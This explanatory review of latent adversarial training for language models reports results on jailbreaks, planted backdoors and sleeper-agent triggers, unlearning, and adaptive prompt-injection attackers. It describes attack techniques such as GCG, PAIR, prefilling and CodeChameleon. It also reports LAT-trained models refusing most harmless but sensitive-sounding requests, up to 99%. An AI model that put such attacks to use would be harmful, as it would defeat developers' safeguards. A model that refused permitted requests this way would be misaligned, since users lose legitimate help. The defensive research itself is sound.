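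Their attack looks for the largest perturbation that changes the loss by no more than a set amount, rather than the most damaging perturbation of a given size. The limit on the loss is meant to preserve the question's meaning, just as a small pixel budget preserves what a photograph shows. Training on these perturbations improved the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The win rate is the share of answers that a judge model rates above GPT-4's, and the worst case counts only the least successful paraphrase of each question.

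### Why this is not on-manifold training

The decoder in on-manifold training rules out most directions of change. LAT has no decoder, so its perturbations can leave the set of activations that real inputs produce. In the two-activation model, that set is the line where the second activation is zero, and LAT trains on points on both sides of it.

LAT can perturb hidden activations into states that the developer could not produce from any input, and Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage. If LAT were limited to states the developer could produce, it would be no better than a search over inputs at finding unknown failures. However, some of the failures it finds may never occur.

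### Earlier relatives

Casper and colleagues trace LAT to work on image classifiers. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used it on ImageNet in 2018, and Kumari and colleagues applied it to networks that had already been adversarially trained. Both groups wanted better resistance to ordinary norm-bounded pixel attacks and better accuracy on clean images. Casper and colleagues instead used the method to target failures unlike the attack used in training.

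Embedding-space training perturbs a language model's token embeddings. It is the special case of LAT in which f is only the table that turns tokens into embeddings. Most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text. Xhonneux and colleagues used this method in 2024 to train language models against jailbreaks, calling it continuous adversarial training. Casper and colleagues used it as their version of input-space adversarial training for text models, so their text experiments compare perturbations at an early layer with perturbations at a slightly later one. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed both the embeddings and later-layer activations at once in their jailbreak experiments.

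### Starting from a real jailbreak

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the coverage problem by centring the search on different text instead of enlarging the perturbation budget. For half of the training batches, it rewrites each harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as appealing to authority, and then runs PGD on the embeddings of the rewritten request. For the other half, it runs PGD on the embeddings of the original request. Training therefore covers embeddings near text that an attacker might send, including text far from the original wording.

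The MixAT paper tests each model on 40 harmful requests, using the plain request and six kinds of attack, and counts a failure if any attempt works. The table gives the best result for each earlier method where the paper tests more than one version. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered before and after MixAT training. Many of these requests sound dangerous.

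| Model | No defence | Embedding-space training | LAT | MixAT | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% |

MixAT is clearly the most robust, but three of the four models now refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Embedding-space training has the same problem. On Llama 3, more attacks succeeded against LAT, but it answered 63.6% of the harmless requests. The figures for LAT may also be too pessimistic, because the MixAT team trained most of those models and found LAT hard to tune. The 40.0% comes from a model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and when the MixAT team tried to reproduce it with the public code, they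 got no lower than 67.5%.

How the two kinds of perturbation are combined seems to matter. Training on rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings in separate batches gave failure rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Starting the perturbations from the rewritten text gave 15.0% and 25.0%. However, there were only 40 requests, so the gap on Zephyr is three requests.

*MixAT* also confirms that adversarial examples for language models need to be computed on the current weights. Computing all of them in advance on the original model roughly doubled the failure rate on both Zephyr and Llama 3. Generating fresh examples takes little time here. Training Zephyr took just over two hours on one H200 GPU, compared with one hour and 40 minutes for LAT. Adding some GCG attacks to the mixture halved the failure rate again, to 7.5%, but training took 16 hours.

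### Training a small correction instead of the whole model

Standard LAT can update all of a model's weights and runs the network many times to compute each attack. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) reduces the computing resources needed for both steps.

They freeze the model and train a small module that edits the residual stream at one layer:

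h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few directions in activation space. Rh measures how far the activations h extend along those directions, and Wh + b gives the target values for those measurements. The formula replaces the measured values with the targets and leaves everything else in h unchanged. For example, if h is (3, 1), R picks out the second number, and Wh + b equals 0.2, the result is (3, 0.2). Training adjusts R, W and b, which amount to about 0.01% of the model's weights.

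One method reduces the compute needed for the attack by removing a quarter of the neurons from the model's MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and running PGD on this smaller copy. It then applies the perturbation to the full model, as in a transfer attack. The choice of neurons is crucial. The method keeps those with the largest product of activation and gradient, because removing them would change the loss most.

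The table shows how often GCG fooled three models that classify film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | No defence | Full LAT | Low-rank LAT | Computation saved per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 31% |

The average saving is 29.6%, but it is smallest on the largest model, where it would matter most. The reduction in memory is a stronger argument for the method, since peak use fell by 57% to 74%. On Qwen, the method protected less well than full LAT against random strings of tokens, which succeeded 38% of the time rather than 6%. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it isn't known how well the method would stop a chatbot from writing harmful text.

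Their experiments also give some evidence about where to intervene. Correcting only the last token's activations left Pythia vulnerable to 61% of GCG attacks, while correcting the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. In a transformer, the attention mechanism lets later tokens use the activations of earlier ones, so a perturbation at an uncorrected position can still reach the output. Correcting a very late layer also worked poorly, presumably because the perturbation had already spread.

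The smaller copy must closely resemble the original. When the copy had half of its neurons removed instead of a quarter, attacks on the trained classifier succeeded 89% of the time, because perturbations computed on the copy no longer had much effect on the full model.

### Finding failures without a target

A targeted attack always steers the model towards the harmful answer that the developer supplied. Real jailbreaks produce more varied failures, such as answering in another language, playing a character or writing the harmful content as code. In October 2026, *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) proposed an attack that looks for many different failures at once and needs no harmful answers from the developer.

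The attack learns 64 directions. It adds each one to the activations at layer 10, at every token position, and measures how the activations at layer 20 change. It averages this change over eight harmful requests, so that a direction scores well only if it has a similar effect on all eight. The 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix C, and the attack adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values.

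The nuclear norm is higher when the changes are large and different from each other. With two directions, each causing a change of length 3, the norm is 6 if the changes are perpendicular and about 4.2 if they are identical. The attack therefore gains more from finding a second kind of change than from repeating the first.

This objective has no term for harm. It relies on the model initially refusing these requests, so a large change to its later activations often produces something other than a refusal. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two updates. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under all of the learned directions. On benign requests, the perturbation is also present, and a KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues remove the perturbation for that step.

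Chen and colleagues compared the method with targeted LAT on seven jailbreaks. They used StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The table shows each model's average score over the seven attacks and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests it refused.

| Model | Harm score: original | Harm score: targeted | Harm score: target-free | Wrong refusals: original | Wrong refusals: targeted | Wrong refusals: target-free |
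|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

The clearest gain was against CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request as a programming task. Targeted LAT barely reduced the attack's score on any of the models (on Qwen, it fell from 23.3 to 19.9), while the target-free method brought it down to 6.3. The results for wrong refusals may look somewhat better than they should, because the training data included 1,000 requests from the same benchmark, though not the ones used in the test.

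Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of the directions. On Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with a single targeted direction. But they didn't test 64 similar directions, so their results don't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using more than one direction.

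The developer still needs harmful requests, refusals and a suitable perturbation strength. Chen and colleagues set the strength to 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for the other two models. On Qwen, weaker perturbations produced too few failures to learn from, and stronger ones made the model refuse more harmless requests.

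## Does training on hidden activations stop failures that nobody listed?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) often makes a model more resistant to attacks and backdoors that were not used in its training. The gains vary greatly between data sets, and side effects were larger in later tests than in the original experiments. Retraining tests suggest that LAT leaves much of the unwanted knowledge in the model.

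The two main sets of experiments date from 2024 and used models with fewer than 10 billion weights. One tested whether LAT helps when the developer has no examples of the failure. In the other, the developer had examples of the bad behaviour but not of the inputs that cause it.

### Unseen attacks on an image classifier

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues first planted eight backdoors in a ResNet-50 classifier by training it on altered ImageNet photographs. Each backdoor made the network give a wrong label when a particular trigger appeared in the image. Four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and the other four were natural features that already appear in some photographs.

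They then trained the network for one more epoch on clean photographs, with no planted patches or deliberately wrong labels. Each run used PGD on the pixels, PGD on the hidden activations (LAT), or random changes to the hidden activations. They tested the networks on all eight backdoors and on 18 kinds of attack from an existing collection, leaving out FGSM and PGD because those resemble the attack used in pixel training.

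For each method, they tried several perturbation budgets and saved the network at several points in each run. Every saved network had a change in clean accuracy and a change in robust accuracy, and the best combinations form a curve. A larger area under the curve means that the developer has better trade-offs to choose from. LAT's improvement in this area exceeded that of pixel training by:

- 68% for the 18 unseen attacks
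- 68% for the patch backdoors
- 1.5% for the natural-feature backdoors.

These are relative gains in area, so a 68% gain is not 68 points of accuracy. LAT also beat random perturbations of the same size, which suggests that searching for harmful perturbations matters.

One possible explanation for the tiny gain on natural features is that clean ImageNet photographs contain some of these features with correct labels, so any further training on those photographs could weaken the backdoors. This would not apply to planted patches, which never appear in clean photographs.

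LAT's large gains are partly due to a weak baseline. Most networks from most of the pixel-training runs became less robust to the 18 attacks. The researchers who collected the attacks had found that pixel training could help against them, and some runs here did improve robustness. One epoch of fine-tuning is also much less than full PGD adversarial training, so the experiment does not show that LAT would beat PGD training done from the start.

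Casper and colleagues also used robustness results to choose the layer, which a developer facing an unknown attack could not do.

### Smaller and less consistent gains on text

The same study also trained a text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, to recognise passages that describe someone being injured. This time, each of the eight backdoors was a single mislabelled passage, repeated 250 times in the training data. The researchers then trained the classifier further on clean passages and tested it on the eight mislabelled passages and on adversarial passages written by people.

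LAT's advantage over embedding-space training, again measured by area under the curve, was only 1.1% for the human-written attacks and 1.0% for the backdoors. LAT helped most where clean and robust performance were fairly balanced. At other points on the curve, embedding-space training or random perturbations sometimes did better. The two adversarial methods were more alike than in the image experiment, since both perturbed the model near its input.

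For text generation, Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They also added 25 poisoned examples for each of eight keywords, so that each keyword triggered a nonsense string. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples and measured how readily it still predicted the undesirable text and the nonsense strings.

The experiment used two collections of conversations. On BeaverTails, whose answers are labeled for harmfulness, LAT gave better trade-offs than embedding-space training for forgetting undesirable text. On Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, the methods performed similarly, probably because the two kinds of answer were so alike that a model could not forget one without losing the other.

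LAT removed the backdoors better when the model trained on Anthropic's conversations, but embedding-space training removed them better when it trained on BeaverTails. The keywords and nonsense strings were the same in both cases, so changing the ordinary training text was enough to change which method worked better.

### Training can strengthen a backdoor

Some Llama 2 runs made the backdoors stronger. This happened with LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations, depending on the settings and when training stopped. Since random perturbations could do it, the effect does not require an adversarial search.

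Hubinger and colleagues reported a similar problem earlier in 2024. They built a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved harmfully when its prompt indicated the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

If LAT makes a model more likely to misbehave when a trigger appears, a developer who does not know the trigger has no direct way to notice. The model may still do better on every available test. Developers therefore cannot assume that LAT is harmless when it fails to help.

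### Jailbreaks

The full method of Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with targeted LAT and perturbed embeddings. The table shows how often several kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
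| Prefilling (the attacker starts the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searches for a string of tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (searches for a string of tokens) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

None of these jailbreaks appeared in training, so the model learned to resist attacks that nobody had listed. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement in four of the six rows, and for all of it on plain requests. PAIR is the exception, because refusal training made the model more vulnerable to it and the full method reversed this.

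The Llama 3 results do not separate the effect of perturbing hidden layers from that of perturbing embeddings. The Llama 2 results include training with embedding perturbations alone, which cut jailbreak success rates from between 8% and 28%, depending on the jailbreak, to between 0% and 4.3%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness of the methods tested, but success rates were already so low that there was little room for improvement. Against AutoPrompt, for example, the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.6%.

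After R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, jailbreak attempts on Llama 2 succeeded between 0% and 7.3% of the time, but the training took 6,558 times the computation of plain refusal training. The full method, which adds LAT to embedding-space training, took nine times the computation of plain refusal training, about the same as embedding-space training alone.

The side effects looked small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 originally scored 0.638, then 0.639 after refusal training and 0.613 after the full method. The trained model also answered 99.8% of the harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

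The measured attack success rates depend heavily on the grader. The figures above come from StrongREJECT, an automated grader. When Sheshadri and colleagues used the automated grader from the HarmBench benchmark instead, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 rose from 19.7% to 59.6%, and the rate for many-shot attacks on the original Llama 2 rose from 20.8% to 94.9%. The ranking of the defences stayed broadly the same, but rates from different graders are not comparable.

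### Backdoors with unknown triggers

The same study tested LAT on five language models from a competition to find hidden triggers. Each model gave safe answers unless the prompt contained a certain keyword, which made it comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without LAT, on a general collection of harmful and harmless answers.

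A separate model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Very negative scores mean that the backdoor still works. The table shows the scores of four of the five models with the trigger present. For comparison, the last column gives the LAT-trained model's score without the trigger.

| Trigger | Original model | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
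| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger, moving the score from −12.1 to −12.7. Competitors had tried to reconstruct the triggers, but DPO did no better on this model when training included one team's guesses. With LAT and the same guesses, the score rose to 2.4.

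LAT's clearest success is against backdoors. It greatly weakened backdoors that ordinary training barely affected, and it usually lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem.

The last two columns of the table show that LAT did not remove the backdoors completely, because adding the trigger still lowered the score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points. The drop was largest for the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, whose answers with the trigger remained much less safe than its answers without it.

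The developer also had to know roughly what the hidden behaviour was. Harmful answers are an obvious thing to train against. A backdoor that made a model insert subtle errors into code would need different examples, and a developer who had not thought of that failure would not have them. Targeted LAT therefore handles unlisted triggers better than unlisted kinds of misbehaviour.

### Later tests found larger side effects

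*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares LAT with its own defence on four models and 12 jailbreaks. That defence uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The defence finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model runs.

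The table shows how LAT affected each model. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. Utility is the average of a test of following precise instructions, a rating of how well written the answers are, and MMLU.

| Model | Safety: before → after LAT | Utility: before → after LAT | Instruction following: before → after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 65.7 → 44.6 |
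| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 81.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 84.5 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 80.2 → 76.5 |

LAT made every model safer, but it left Llama nearly useless while barely harming Qwen. Gemma 2 9B lost less than two points on MMLU but 55 points on instruction following, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

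The sparse-autoencoder defence lets the developer choose how much utility to give up, but neither it nor LAT was better on every model. On Llama, Assogba and colleagues report that their defence was about as safe as LAT and lost much less utility. On Qwen, with its loss on each utility test limited to 10 points, their defence scored lower than LAT on both safety (70.4 against 79.5) and utility (79.5 against 83.1). On the two Gemma models, LAT reached high safety and kept far more utility than the sparse-autoencoder defence did at its strongest setting.

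The designers of a competing method ran this test, although LAT had about twice as much training data. They describe one set of LAT settings for all four models. Their stated objective also lacks the separate loss on harmless conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used to preserve ordinary abilities. If the training left out this loss too, its absence could explain part of the damage.

### Refusing harmless requests

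LAT can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *MixAT* and the work on target-free attacks, described in the previous section, both found LAT-trained Llama 3 models that refused more than a third of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result. On 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous and many models refuse them, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% and the LAT-trained version refused 99%.

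A model that refuses almost anything sensitive will score very well against jailbreaks without learning to recognise them. The harmless requests in the 2024 study were apparently too easy to expose this problem. General knowledge tests also miss it, because questions about history or algebra aren't sensitive. Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT training when general abilities began to decline, but the model still refused nearly every prompt in the harder test.

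The researchers acknowledge that stopping early also made LAT look less robust than in the original study. Longer training would have lowered the attack success rate further but harmed the model's abilities more.

### Training without any harmful examples

Merzouk and colleagues' own method gives stronger evidence that robustness can spread to unlisted failures. They applied LAT to just 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", none of which is a harmful request. The attack perturbs the embeddings and four hidden layers to make the model agree with each statement, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

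On Qwen3-8B, the new method cut the success rate to zero or nearly zero for plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak after 30 training steps. With standard LAT, which used 4,947 harmful requests, about 5% of plain harmful requests still succeeded after 100 steps, though the amount of work per step differs between the two methods. On Llama 3, standard LAT did slightly better against some attacks.

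Mistral-7B, which has had less safety training, improved less evenly. After eight steps, GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but plain harmful requests still worked 33% of the time, down from 79%, and PAIR worked 25% of the time. Plain requests and PAIR both use ordinary language, so resistance to GCG's strange strings of tokens did not fully carry over to requests that people might write.

The Qwen model's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 53% to 66%, which could mean that the training simply teaches the model to refuse. But this rate is far below the 99% for standard LAT. When Merzouk and colleagues removed a sentence from their training prompt that allowed the model to decline a question, 4% of plain harmful requests succeeded, so the sentence was not responsible for most of the effect.

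Their control experiments show that attack rates can mislead, because a model can score as safer when it has stopped working properly, whatever values the training was supposed to teach. Training the model to give the opposite answers, such as agreeing with "I insult people", could also bring the success rate of plain harmful requests down to 5% or less. So could training on randomly shuffled answers or on statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. These versions badly damaged the model's general abilities.

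### Layers, budgets and data

Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to set up than input-space training. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers than from perturbing one, and they had to mix in ordinary training examples to keep training stable. Training became unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2.

The personality experiments were less sensitive to some of these choices. Perturbing one layer at a time worked best around layers 8 to 16 of Qwen3-8B and much less well at the embeddings or near the output. Attack rates kept falling as the budget increased, but only a little once it passed 1. The researchers used a budget of 6 and the same layers for all three models.

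The choice of data mattered much more. Training only on undesirable statements preserved at least 19% more general ability than any other version tested, at a similar attack rate. Adding desirable statements, with "I agree" as the correct answer, made the trade-off worse. The researchers had not expected this and offer only a tentative explanation.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a model on a fixed list of jailbreaks can be misleading, even if the model never saw them in training. The personality study ran GCG and AutoPrompt against the finished model, so those attacks could use its gradients, but it did not include an attack designed for the new training method. Such an attack might find a weakness that the standard ones miss.

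Activation consistency training, a related method, has been tested harder. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) studied it in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, using five models that write out their reasoning before answering. The method pairs a plain request with a misleading version of the same request. It then trains the model so that its activations on the misleading version match those on the plain one at the last few tokens before the reply. Like LAT, it works on internal states instead of answers, but it is not a form of LAT because it doesn't search for a perturbation.

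Shah and colleagues compared activation training with training on the model's full written output. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, rewarding it when its prompts succeeded. These attackers defeated the undefended models nearly 100% of the time. With activation training, the jailbreak success rate was close to zero on three of the five models, while output training was much less reliable.

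They ran a similar comparison on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has been asked to process. The results for GPT-OSS-20B show how much the choice of test can matter:

| Test | Attack success: output training | Attack success: activation training |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark of fixed attacks | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| Attacker trained against the defended model | 57.4% | 37.0% |

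Output training looked much better on the fixed attacks but did worse against the adaptive attacker. On Gemma 4, neither defence withstood the adaptive attacker in the injection test.

These experiments make it more plausible that training on internal states can produce robustness that lasts when attackers adapt, but they do not show that LAT does this. Activation consistency training also needs examples of misleading prompts, which LAT was meant not to need.

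### Does LAT remove a behaviour or suppress it?

Ordinary fine-tuning may leave a model's harmful abilities intact and teach it when not to use them. The original case for LAT is that perturbing the hidden activations can bring those abilities back during training, so the weight updates might remove them as well as lowering attack rates.

Unlearning experiments test this more directly than jailbreak experiments do. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make Zephyr-7B forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security by adding LAT to two existing methods, gradient ascent and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Gradient ascent lowers the probability the model assigns to the unwanted text. RMU pushes the model's activations on that text towards a fixed random direction, while keeping its activations on other text the same.

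They then retrained each model on only two examples from the forgotten material, repeating them for up to 20 steps, and recorded its best score on a multiple-choice test. The table shows two of the four comparisons. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test and method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with LAT | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
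| Computer security, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| Computer security, RMU with LAT | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

After retraining on two short examples, the model unlearned with gradient ascent alone recovered its full biology score. Unlearning with LAT had brought the score close to random guessing, but retraining recovered about 80% of the loss. Two short examples cannot teach a model enough biology to answer a wide range of questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and retraining made it accessible again.

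With LAT, retraining closed an average of 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 74.7% without it. The LAT models still scored lower after retraining, which is an advantage for a defender, but they did not necessarily relearn more slowly. In the biology comparison, the LAT model regained 28.5 points and the other model 25.6. In the computer-security comparison, both regained 6.6. The LAT model finished lower in both cases because it had started lower.

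LAT had a similar effect when the task was to forget the Harry Potter books. Llama 2's familiarity score was 0.575 when the prompt included a summary of the story. Unlearning reduced it to 0.116, and adding LAT reduced it to 0.039. The knowledge became harder to bring out with a prompt, but we can't tell from prompting alone whether it is gone.

Sheshadri and colleagues say that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and they did not examine those mechanisms. The retraining results fit suppression better than removal, at least for knowledge. The backdoor triggers also still had some effect, which suggests that removal was incomplete.

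Activation consistency training is a clear example of strong suppression. Shah and colleagues measured the average difference it made to Qwen3-8B's activations just before the reply. Adding this difference to the original model at high strength made it refuse almost every jailbreak. The trained model complied with most of them once the researchers subtracted the difference, so it had kept the ability to give harmful answers.
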